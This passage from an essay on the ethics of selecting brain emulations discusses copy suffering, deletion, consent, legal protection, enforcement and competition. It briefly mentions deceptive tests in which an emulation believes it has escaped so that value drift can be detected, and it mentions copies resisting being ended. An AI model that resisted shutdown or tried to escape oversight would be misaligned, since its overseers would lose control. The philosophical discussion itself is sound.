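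Bradley and Saad (2025) examine a similar process in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that adjusts an emulation called Emma by trial and error until she is useful and safe, which takes millions of subjective years and involves deleting many versions of her. They identify ten ways this would probably wrong her. Besides making her suffer and destroying her copies, the company creates her for its own purposes even though it can foresee the harm, and it repeatedly deceives her. For example, it lets her believe she has escaped so that it can see what she would do with her freedom. An owner who wanted to detect value drift would need tests like this, so protecting the world from the selected emulation would mean treating the candidates worse.

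The owner might argue that the benefits to later, happier copies outweigh the harm to the failed copies. Bradley and Saad reply that benefiting one person doesn't make up for wronging another. People who care only about total happiness could reject this reply, but few accept the owner's reasoning in medical experiments on humans.

A better defence is to monitor each copy's brain for signs of distress and stop the copy as soon as any appear. Bradley and Saad doubt this would work for Emma, whose early brain states are so unusual that neuroscientists might not recognise suffering in them. They also note that the company has an incentive to prevent only the appearance of suffering. A normal adult brain with small alterations should be easier to interpret than Emma's early brain, so monitoring by someone other than the owner might prevent much of the harm.

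### Whether ending a copy is like forgetting

Hanson's 1994 essay compares the end of a short-lived copy to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. The person survives in other copies and loses only the experiences since the last copying. Hanson expected selection to favour emulations that see it this way. Many people might already be able to, since Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the survey asked about a person with a single successor, whereas a short-lived copy would have to see itself as surviving in other copies that will never remember what it experienced after it was made.

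*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, doubts his expectation that spurs won't resist being ended, since each would be a fully aware person. The reviewer concedes that spurs with only enough computing time for their task would have little chance to organise a revolt.

The comparison with forgetting works best for an unaltered copy that has existed for an hour. It weakens as the test gets longer, since a copy that has spent a subjective year on a research project would lose a year's work and friendships. A heavily altered copy may also have no close equivalent among the survivors. And forgetting doesn't undo suffering. A patient who wakes during surgery was still in pain, even if they later remember nothing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. On that view, testing 100 duplicates of a suffering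 copy would produce 100 times as much suffering.

### What consent would require

Emma couldn't consent to the process that created her, because she didn't exist beforehand. Selection among emulations starts with an adult who could consent, which is a real moral advantage. But about 98% of the altered copies in the weekend run would be worse than their source, so a volunteer who regarded every copy as a future self should expect to wake up worse than before.

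People in medical trials can also change their minds. Bradley and Saad point out that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent later, especially when the process changes the person's psychology. They add that the standard of consent should be higher when the treatment mainly benefits someone else, as it is for people who donate a kidney to a stranger. Selection also makes consent less informative, because an owner who keeps only cooperative copies will soon have emulations that agree to anything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a single unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

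If the law gave every failed copy the right to live on for 50 subjective years, selection would become far more expensive. At $1 an hour, the version with 1,000 copies per round costs about $130 million in computing. Running its 131,000 altered copies for those 50 years would cost about $57 billion. An owner might pause them instead, which would take 170 to 340 million one-terabyte drives if a saved copy needs as much space as a running one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AIs in a similar way so that people could compensate them later. Bradley and Saad object that saving copies increases the number of minds someone has wrongly created, and that someone could still delete them eventually.

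### Who would enforce the rules, and who would break them

An owner could break any such law on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor all hardware capable of running digital minds. An emulated inspector could examine a computer, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else to keep legitimate secrets private.

Chomanski distrusts any single protector, including a government, because officials can also be selfish or ignorant. He considers licences for people who create emulations, and ethics boards like those that review medical research, but finds little evidence that the existing boards protect their subjects. He prefers to let emulations pay competing protection agencies, or choose among countries that compete for their taxes. This might work for an emulation with a career, but a test copy has no income to pay for protection. Two of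 his other suggestions suit it better. The volunteer could hire an agency before the scan, or the law could let outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages.

This is nearly the opposite of the monopoly that the critic favoured to limit value drift. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also tentatively recommend developing emulation with open scientific methods and free software. Their argument depends on whether people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If they can't, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who stole a scan could run the search.

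Without effective rules, the people most willing to experiment might be the least suited to it. The critic pointed out that early scanning would destroy the brain and might well fail, so the first volunteers would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. Of those, only people who weren't horrified by the prospect of many broken copies would go on to evolve copies of themselves. Both filters would probably remove people who worry about keeping their values stable. But the critic also noted that people who are enthusiastic about uploading currently tend to be concerned about AI safety. Another participant suggested scanning cryonically preserved brains, starting with those of safety-minded volunteers, but feared that competition between groups would spoil any such plan.

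Competition could also push cautious owners to take the same risks. Shulman argues that if some alterations raise both productivity and the chance of insanity or changed values, firms that refuse them may lose their market to firms that accept them.
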